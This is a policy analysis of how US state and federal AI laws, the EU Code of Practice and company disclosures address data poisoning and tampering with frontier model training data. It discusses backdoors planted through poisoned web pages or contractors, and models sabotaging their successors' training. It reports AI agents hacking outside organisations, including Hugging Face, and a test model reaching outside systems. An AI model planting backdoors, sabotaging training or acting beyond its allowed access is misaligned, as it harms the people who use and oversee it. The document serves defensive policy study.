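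SB 53 makes the problem slightly worse by treating broken promises more harshly than false statements. It excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It makes no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework, though a minor failure should bring a smaller fine.

The incentive is real but limited. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer, and several developers earn far more than that. A developer can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Some will accept the legal risk of giving details because large customers want them, but lawyers tend to recommend leaving them out, which costs nothing.

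Careful drafting could remove much of this risk by requiring developers to report past results rather than make promises they might break. For example, a law could require them to state how many tests of their filters they ran in the past year and what share of planted samples the filters caught. Only a false report would then be a violation, not a bad result, and the good-faith exception would protect honest mistakes. In SB 53's terms, such figures belong in the transparency report, and the framework could stay fairly general.

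### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed a bill rewriting it to resemble California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). All three laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same revenue limit and the same ten topics.

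| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practices to describe | Securing unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | Same wording | Same wording |
| Detail required | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
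| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
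| Who sues for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois do not apply to the poisoned dataset, because neither state counts it as an incident. New York's requirement for detail matters more. A developer that writes one bland sentence about securing its weights risks a fine for publishing a noncompliant framework, so vagueness is no longer clearly the safe choice. But the requirement covers only the ten topics, so a developer can still say nothing about training data.

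New York accepted weaker powers elsewhere when it rewrote its act. The original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Under the amended act, as in California, developers keep the unredacted text.

New York, unlike California, has a regulator that can add to the list. The new office may make rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The act gives examples, such as information after a critical safety incident, but does not limit the office to them. New York could therefore probably require developers to disclose training data security practices without passing another law. The office would have to show that such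 a rule fits the act's purpose by linking data poisoning to catastrophic risk. The experiment by Souly and colleagues would provide only limited support, because it made models produce gibberish rather than cause catastrophic harm.

In California, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover, but it cannot extend what developers must disclose, so a new disclosure duty would need a new law. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will be able to recommend changes in its annual reports, which begin in January 2029. Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits. Some of its duties start in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

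The firm also argues that the three laws together amount to "a de facto national compliance standard", because the big developers operate in all three states and across the country. If so, a single state could change what everyone learns about training data, because a framework that a developer posts online to comply with New York's law can also be read in Texas. Since a new duty in one state could have national effects, a developer that objects to it will probably complain to Congress.

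### The federal bills

Weights have received most of the attention in Washington too. A draft federal bill from June 2026 called for studies on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source infrastructure, according to *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum. The draft would also have overridden state laws that regulate how developers build frontier models, including training requirements. It might well have overridden a state rule on training data security.

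On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main duties as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), follows the state laws in defining a frontier AI framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Under that definition, as under the state laws, data poisoning matters only as a possible cause of catastrophe.

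The July bill could also limit what states do. According to the lawmakers' summary, as Ripon Advance reports it, the bill is meant to keep rules from differing between states and would set a single national standard for what developers disclose, how they assess catastrophic risk, which incidents they report and how auditors check them. If Congress passed it in that form, states might no longer be free to require developers to disclose their training data security.

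## The EU Code of Practice: checking training data for tampering

The European Union already has the kind of rule that the American laws lack. Most of the leading AI developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to "checking training data for indications of tampering" and to describing their security measures to a regulator. But the commitment to check is a single line in an appendix, listed under insider threats. It doesn't specify how thorough the check must be, and the public may learn very little about it.

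### How a voluntary code fills in a legal duty

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Under Article 55, the developer must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, includes datasets among the things a developer could secure, along with weights, algorithms and servers. Recitals help to interpret a law but create no duties.

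The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, supplies the missing detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, divide the duties for the most capable models into ten commitments, each with more specific measures. They note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. However, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it has confirmed the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

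The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and DeepSeek is not on the list. The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

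According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance through other means. Meta must therefore provide adequate cybersecurity for its models, just as OpenAI must, but it has not promised to check its training data and could argue that its other measures are enough. That argument might not succeed. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* states that the Code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories' alternative measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, similarly expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

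### From the commitment to the check

Under Commitment 6, signatories protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. They first set a Security Goal, which names the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", defined as groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation and start with no access to the company.

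Measure 6.2 then requires security measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix pairs each objective with a way of achieving it. Much of it covers protecting model weights through a register of every stored copy, encryption, and access limits. The entry on training data, the last in the part about insider threats, calls for checking the data for signs of tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use.

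A developer may replace the check with another measure that achieves the same objective. This flexibility is sensible because techniques will change and some alternatives may work better. For example, a developer could keep a signed log of every change to its datasets and require two people to approve each one. This would make sabotage by an employee much harder, and arguably do more than an occasional scan. But these controls protect data only after it arrives. If somebody poisoned a web page before the developer's crawler fetched it, the log would show only that the page was added.

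Developers may also introduce their security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This approach suits weights, which become more valuable to a thief as the model improves, but it protects training data poorly because poison can enter before the model has any capabilities. If a developer waited until a model became dangerous to check the data, the model would already have learned from it. The developer could still discover a problem before release, but might then have to repeat some of the training.

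The chapter mentions tampering or filtering in two other places, both times as an option. Measure 3.1 lists reviews of training data "for indications of data poisoning or tampering" among eight methods of gathering information about a risk. Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safety measures, including filtering and cleaning training data, for instance to remove data that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning. A developer can use other methods on either list without explaining why it left these out. Under Appendix 4, by contrast, a developer that skips the check must replace it with something else and justify the choice.

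### Outsiders, weaker models and the missing standard

Commitment 6 covers risks that could arise from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", and poisoning a public web page involves none of these. The tampering check is narrower still because it appears under a heading about insider threats. The glossary defines these as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources in the organisation, along with accidental leaks. This might cover a contractor who writes examples straight into a post-training dataset, but it would not cover a stranger who buys an expired domain to plant poisoned data.

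There is a reasonable case for a broader reading. The objective refers to sabotage of training without limiting who commits it, and buying expired domains for $1,000 is well within the budget of the outside attackers that every Security Goal must cover. Samwald and colleagues also want every measure interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A check for poisoned text will often find it regardless of who put it there. But a developer that only checked whether anyone had altered its files after they reached the company could cite the heading in its defense.

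The Code goes further than the American laws' clause on weights in addressing one kind of insider, the AI model itself. Appendix 4 explicitly includes sabotage by models, the danger that Charnock and colleagues raised about models used for in-house research.

The Code also exempts a model from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since few people would bother to steal a model worse than one they can get for free, but it doesn't make sense for tampering. If a bank's assistant runs on a cheaper model with a backdoor, the bank isn't protected by a better model being available elsewhere. Developers sell cheaper models alongside their best ones, and some of these could be exempt even though many people use them. The optional provisions on reviewing and filtering data would still apply to them.

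Where the check does apply, the Code doesn't specify how good it has to be. A developer could check for tampering by searching a small sample for strange characters, comparing every file with a stored hash, or planting malicious examples and measuring how many its filters catch. The difference matters because a slightly worse filter can make an attack much easier, as Banerjee and Aarne's calculation showed. The Code generally requires "appropriate" measures, meaning suitable and necessary for their purpose, and the only security guidance it names is RAND's report on securing model weights, which is about theft.

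The European Commission could fill this gap with guidance, as it has started to do elsewhere. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, and turns part of it into a detailed checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published anything similar for Commitment 6. A short checklist for the tampering check could cover which datasets the developer checked, at what stage, by what method, and how it tested that the method works.

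### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure the developer has implemented, and how those measures meet the goal. The developer must also justify any departure from Appendix 4. A developer that replaced the tampering check with a signed log would therefore have to explain to the AI Office why the log reduces the risk of sabotage just as well.

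The AI Office receives this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It also gets unredacted access to the developer's general framework within five business days of the framework's approval. California, by contrast, does not require developers to send anyone the full text of a redacted framework. EU law requires the AI Office to keep commercial secrets confidential.

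In the report, developers must describe the limitations of their safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Measure 7.3 does not require them to describe the limitations of their security measures. A developer has to argue that its tampering check helps to meet the Security Goal, but does not have to report how many planted samples the check missed. The AI Office would learn that the check exists and something about how it works, but would have to ask for figures on how well it performs.

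Timing is another weakness. If the AI Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim report without delay, but this report need only give its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The developer can therefore submit its description of security measures about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

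The public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Developers may remove anything from these summaries that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures, but for training data, a sentence such as "we check our training data for tampering" could probably meet this requirement. Developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that the Code treats as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. California's rule is stronger on one point, because developers there must describe what kind of material they redacted and why. The EU separately requires a public summary of training content, but that summary doesn't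 cover how the developer protects the data.

This arrangement resembles the one Charnock and colleagues recommend for internal models, in which the regulator gets the details and everyone else gets a summary. It relies heavily on the regulator. If the AI Office never asks how a check works, customers and outside researchers have too little information to notice if it is poor.

### If a developer discovers poisoned data

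Under California's law, a developer that found 200 poisoned examples in a vendor's delivery could delete them and tell nobody. The Code's incident rules would usually allow the same.

Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the duty begins only when the developer's model has led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or the developer has good reason to suspect that it did. The duty therefore doesn't cover the 200 examples if no model has trained on them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's rules required OpenAI to report a July 2026 incident in which its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that the rules may not cover future incidents.

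The Code gives some weight to near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model already on sale had been trained on the poisoned examples, the discovery might give the developer reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. The developer would then have to update its Model Report and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. None of the American state laws has an equivalent. But the update would cover only that developer's model, and the Code would not require the developer to warn the vendor's other customers.

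### Article 15 and the British code

The AI Act itself addresses data poisoning by name, but for different products. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers and AI used in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Their security must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The article does not distinguish between company insiders and outsiders on the web, and it does not exempt systems less capable than those people can download.

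The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, often a different company from the one that trained the underlying model. A firm that builds a credit-scoring tool on a frontier model would have to address the risk that the model it bought was poisoned. It could test the finished tool, but it could not inspect the trillions of tokens in the developer's training data. Better disclosure by frontier developers would help these firms as well as regulators, but Article 15 requires security measures without requiring their publication.

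Companies also have more time to prepare. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The UK government's code of practice for AI cybersecurity, from January 2025, has no legal force but is more specific about records than the EU's Code. Its 13 principles are for organisations that build or run AI. It expects developers to consider data poisoning when they analyse threats, and to record where and when they obtained public training data. The EU's Code has no instruction to keep such records, although they would make a tampering check much more useful.

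ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a standard on the British code and published it in 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later as a European Standard, EN 304 223. Adoption is voluntary, and neither the British code nor the standard requires a developer to send its records to a government. The EU's Code could still give the standard some influence, because a Model Report must explain how far a developer's security measures align with relevant international standards. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory whether it keeps the records that ETSI describes. However, the standard sets no minimum share of poisoned data that a filter must catch.

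### What was in force by December 2026

| | Whom it covers | What it requires on poisoned data | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 4 | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, apart from exempt models | A check for tampering, or another way to reduce the risk of sabotage | Voluntary, but the legal duty behind it is enforceable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Measures against data poisoning, where appropriate | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
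| UK code and ETSI standard | Organisations that choose to adopt them | Threat analysis that includes poisoning, and records of data sources | Published and voluntary |

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission could not fine a signatory merely for skipping the tampering check. It would have to show that the developer's cybersecurity was inadequate under Article 55.

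The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She wanted to be sure that developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and the main concern was how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. She also mentioned access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. She did not describe any questions about tampering with training data, although the written questions may have gone further than her summary.

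By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. One of the victims of the hacks, Hugging Face, hosts datasets that developers train on, so a break-in there could also threaten the integrity of training data.

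The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), whereas the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Those staff have to read Model Reports that cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so they could easily read a paragraph about checking training data without asking a follow-up question.

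## What frontier developers now publish about training data security

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish information about how they protect training data, although no American frontier law requires it. OpenAI says it protects the data but gives few details. Anthropic publishes much more, including some unflattering results. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's public roadmap gives a figure for how well the company keeps poisoned data out. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares all five companies, but none of its questions are about tampering.

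### OpenAI's framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which serves as both the company's frontier AI framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. In it, OpenAI lists its "critical assets, including model weights, training data, and customer data" and says it wants to preserve their integrity as well as their confidentiality.

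It then says it protects the weights with encryption, multi-factor authentication, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. It lists no such measures for training data, although joint approval would protect datasets too.

The passage on insider threats is the most telling, because the EU Code puts its check for tampered training data under the same heading. OpenAI says it screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity and runs its models in isolated environments, but it doesn't mention checking the data. OpenAI has signed the Code and calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so it may well run such a check and describe it to the AI Office. The public can't tell whether it does, or whether the contractors it screens include experts who work through vendors such as Mercor.

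OpenAI's framework does not mention poisoning, provenance records or data vendors, though OpenAI may still address them. The company describes its data filters in the training summaries that the EU requires. It also writes that outside assessors test its security controls, but it gives no results.

OpenAI began tightening permissions and network access across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These measures have another purpose, but they could also protect training data, because stricter permissions make it harder for any person or AI to alter a dataset.

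### Anthropic's plans and admissions

Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic announced a compliance framework that covers, among other things, how the company protects model weights. The announcement doesn't mention training data, but it is only a summary. Anthropic reveals more in the roadmaps and risk reports it publishes under its voluntary safety policy.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October, Anthropic (2026) aims to monitor nearly all its AI development by January 2027, partly to make sure that "our model training hasn't been manipulated by insiders or attackers", or by AI models. The company plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. By July 2027, it aims to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights or training. These plans show that Anthropic takes tampering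 seriously, but not how well it can detect tampering today.

The roadmap also reports that Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. Dropping a duplicate check for that reason is sensible, but the results are little evidence of whether the data was poisoned. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample, and a 1% sample of a dataset with 100 poisoned examples would contain one of them on average. An example that plants a backdoor also need not conflict with the constitution.

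An older plan describes methods in more detail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in October 2024 the company planned to scan every incoming software package, require a record of each package's origin, and hire outside experts to simulate attacks by insiders and through the software supply chain. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place. The measures could help against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, but the records of origin covered software, not training data. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the plan was meant to support, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company has since rewritten the whole policy.

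Anthropic's first Risk Report and its report on Claude Mythos Preview each have a section on the risk that a model could poison its successors' training data. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV (2026), Anthropic wrote that it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

The August 2026 Risk Report covers data vendors in the most detail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access over eleven months. Many vendors could not reliably screen out people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited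 a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work.

Anthropic treated both problems as possible misuse of its models. But human feedback goes into post-training, so a malicious contractor might have tampered with a model as well as misused it. Anthropic had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content, and staff then read 92 of the flagged transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. That search would not have found a contractor who praised bad answers whenever a certain phrase appeared. The Next Web does not report whether Anthropic looked for such tampering.

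The same report contains a rare result on how well a training data control works. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft, and the review included the criticism that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some test material had leaked in. Anthropic called the criticism fair. If a company can't always keep out its own test questions, which it can identify, it will have more trouble keeping out text that an attacker has disguised.

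| Developer | Document and date | What it covers | Depth of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Training data as a critical asset; screening of contractors; silent on poisoning, provenance and vendors | That protection exists |
| Anthropic | Security plan, October 2024 | Scans and records of origin for software; simulated insider and supply-chain attacks | How planned controls would work, but mostly for software |
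| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 risk report, February 2026 | Backdoors from poisoning are "especially difficult to catch" | A limitation, without figures |
| Anthropic | Risk Report, August 2026 | Weak screening by vendors; failures to keep data out of training | How well some controls worked |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap, October 2026 | Plans to detect manipulated training; a discontinued review of post-training data | Goals, and the outcome of one review |

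Anthropic can be much more exact about other safeguards. The roadmap compares an automated system for attacking Anthropic's bioweapon filters with the best human attempts, on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the human attempts in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. A developer could report tests of its poisoning filters just as exactly.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

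*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition, scored 13 companies, giving each one point for every kind of information it disclosed from a list of 100. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then challenge their scores.

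The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of this may be due to a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But training data has been a weak area in every edition. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquires its data, and five concern the data's properties, such as its size and languages. The five leading American developers scored as follows:

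| Company and model | Acquiring the data (out of 12) | Properties of the data (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 |

These scores don't measure training data security, because whether a company names its data sources doesn't show whether it checks the data for poisoning. None of the 100 definitions mentions tampering with training data. Three cover how a company processes its data, so a company might describe a poisoning filter in its answer, but it could earn the points without one. The closest security question is about how the company prevents theft or unauthorised release of its model weights, and eight of the 13 companies answered it adequately.

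METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows the same emphasis on theft. It compares twelve companies' policies, including earlier ones from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies the security of model weights as a common element. This is good evidence that these companies have published something about theft, but it doesn't show what they publish about poisoned data.

Companies that signed the EU Code, counting xAI's partial signature, scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the Code makes companies more open. The EU published the Code midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, doubt that it had affected the scores. Most of the gap came from information about how companies release and monitor their models, not from training data. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the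 gap shrinks to about four points.

### Why the companies publish so little

Anthropic says it redacts parts of its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. But it shares the full version with every full-time employee, so the redactions do little against insiders. Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic and Google were willing to describe how they prevent theft, though both cite security when they withhold other information. They think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. Security is therefore a better reason for hiding a filter's design than for refusing to say whether the filter exists.

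Anthropic's other reason is intellectual property. Good data is expensive, and a detailed account of how a company selects and cleans it could help competitors. IBM nevertheless earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, including its data. Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as a sign that companies have a real choice about how much to disclose. But IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so it probably has less to lose from disclosure than a company at the frontier. Trade secrecy also can't explain why a company would withhold the number of vendors it inspected, because that number would be of little use to a competitor.

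Some disclosures carry more legal risk than others. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. A published provenance record could show authors exactly which of their works a developer had copied, while the share of planted samples that a filter caught would not. The state laws also encourage vague wording by fining developers for broken promises. OpenAI's framework fits this explanation, since the company says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps a separate policy for practices that go further. But a short document could equally reflect a lack of interest in the subject.

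The best-supported explanation is that hardly anyone has asked companies to answer publicly. Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected their weights. Wan and colleagues report that some companies later disclosed their measures for the first time because the Index asked them directly about theft. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so their totals aren't comparable.

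Legal requirements seem to have a similar effect. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU Code, to its safety framework. OpenAI earned no points for the properties of o3's data, such as its size, but its EU training summary for GPT-6 Astra now gives a minimum number of tokens. Customers can also push companies to disclose more. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks.

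Anthropic discloses a good deal that the law does not require. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the company's August report for revealing information that it "did not have to disclose". But the rules Anthropic proposes for the whole industry concentrate on weights. Its June Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would count the theft or malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Like the state laws, that wording leaves it unclear whether poisoned data is covered.

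## California's AB 2013: disclosing what the training data is

Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It doesn't require them to say how they protect that data, but the summaries published so far show that companies write very little when an American law makes them describe their training data.

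AB 2013 reaches far more companies than the frontier laws because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians and released since the start of 2022. Developers must post the documentation on their websites before each new release or substantial modification. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises even companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law applies to them.

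### Twelve items, none of them about security

The text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve items that the summary must include:

| What the developer must state | What an outsider could learn about tampering |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Where somebody could have planted poisoned data |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Nothing |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a general range | Very little |
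| 4. Types of data points or labels | Very little |
| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Nothing |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it relied on suppliers, but not how it checked them |
| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Nothing |
| 8. Whether the data includes aggregate consumer information | Nothing |
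| 9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose | That it filters out poison, if it chooses to mention this |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Whether collection overlapped with a known attack |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | Whether it used them before or after a known attack |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Whether another model could have passed on a backdoor |

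The ninth item comes closest to security, because a developer could report a filter that removes poisoned text as data cleaning. But "yes, to improve quality" is probably a complete answer, and a developer that did nothing about poisoning could give the same answer.

In April 2024, the bill required "a description of any cleaning, processing, or modification", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024). This requirement remained when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill, but the final law only requires developers to disclose whether any took place. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace how the bill became vaguer as opponents objected to unclear definitions and weak protection for trade secrets.

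The phrase "security and integrity" appears in AB 2013 only in an exemption. A developer does not have to document a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as a tool that detects intruders.

### What developers have posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it processes data using "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy, and that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information. The summary doesn't disclose whether any of these techniques are meant to detect tampering.

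Shen and colleagues report that Google posted a similarly brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube. They consider Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, with some information about how the company acquires and processes data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, agrees that it may be the best among its peers but finds nothing new or specific in it about processing. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is 10,000 to a million times too low. It also says that its data may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that its sources contain it, which would be true of any dataset. A developer asked about poisoned data could similarly answer that its datasets may include it to the extent that its sources do.

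Being more specific is not hard. QuillBot, which makes writing software, explains in *What sort of training data processing is done* that it filters text for grammar, fluency and clarity and automatically replaces sensitive personal details. QuillBot doesn't mention tampering either, and a grammar filter would not stop a fluent paragraph written to plant a backdoor.

Goodwin expects other developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, these vague early disclosures will become the standard, and a legislature that wants figures about security will have to require them from the start.

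### Three reasons why disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws rest on three fallacies. They sorted possible disclosures by how much they reveal, from describing the data in writing, to confirming whether it includes a particular document, to giving access to the whole dataset. They then listed 14 aims that such laws might serve, including privacy, copyright and fair pay for data workers. For each aim, they worked out the least disclosure that would achieve it and how anybody could verify it. Security is not among the 14. They did not measure AB 2013's effects, since the law had only just come into force.

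The first fallacy is a specification gap, in which a law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model trained on their personal information would need to know whether particular documents were in the training data. AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether its datasets contain any personal information, and any large web dataset obviously does.

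The second is that AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Private parties could not collect penalties, and would have to show that the failure to disclose itself cost them money. A developer that trained on copyrighted data may reasonably choose to break AB 2013, since disclosing that data invites costlier lawsuits.

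Enforcement also requires someone to check whether disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues point to American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that labels on 48% of the products it sampled misstated vitamin A and C content, yet it later gave up random sampling. Training data disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because you can't establish most facts about training data by querying the model.

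The third is an impact gap, in which accurate disclosures change nothing. Readers may not understand them, or may have no better product to switch to because every developer trains on much of the web. Companies can also adapt to the rule instead of improving. After food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they were less likely to be penalized for overreporting. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the AB 2013 postings they examined contains enough information to change training data practices.

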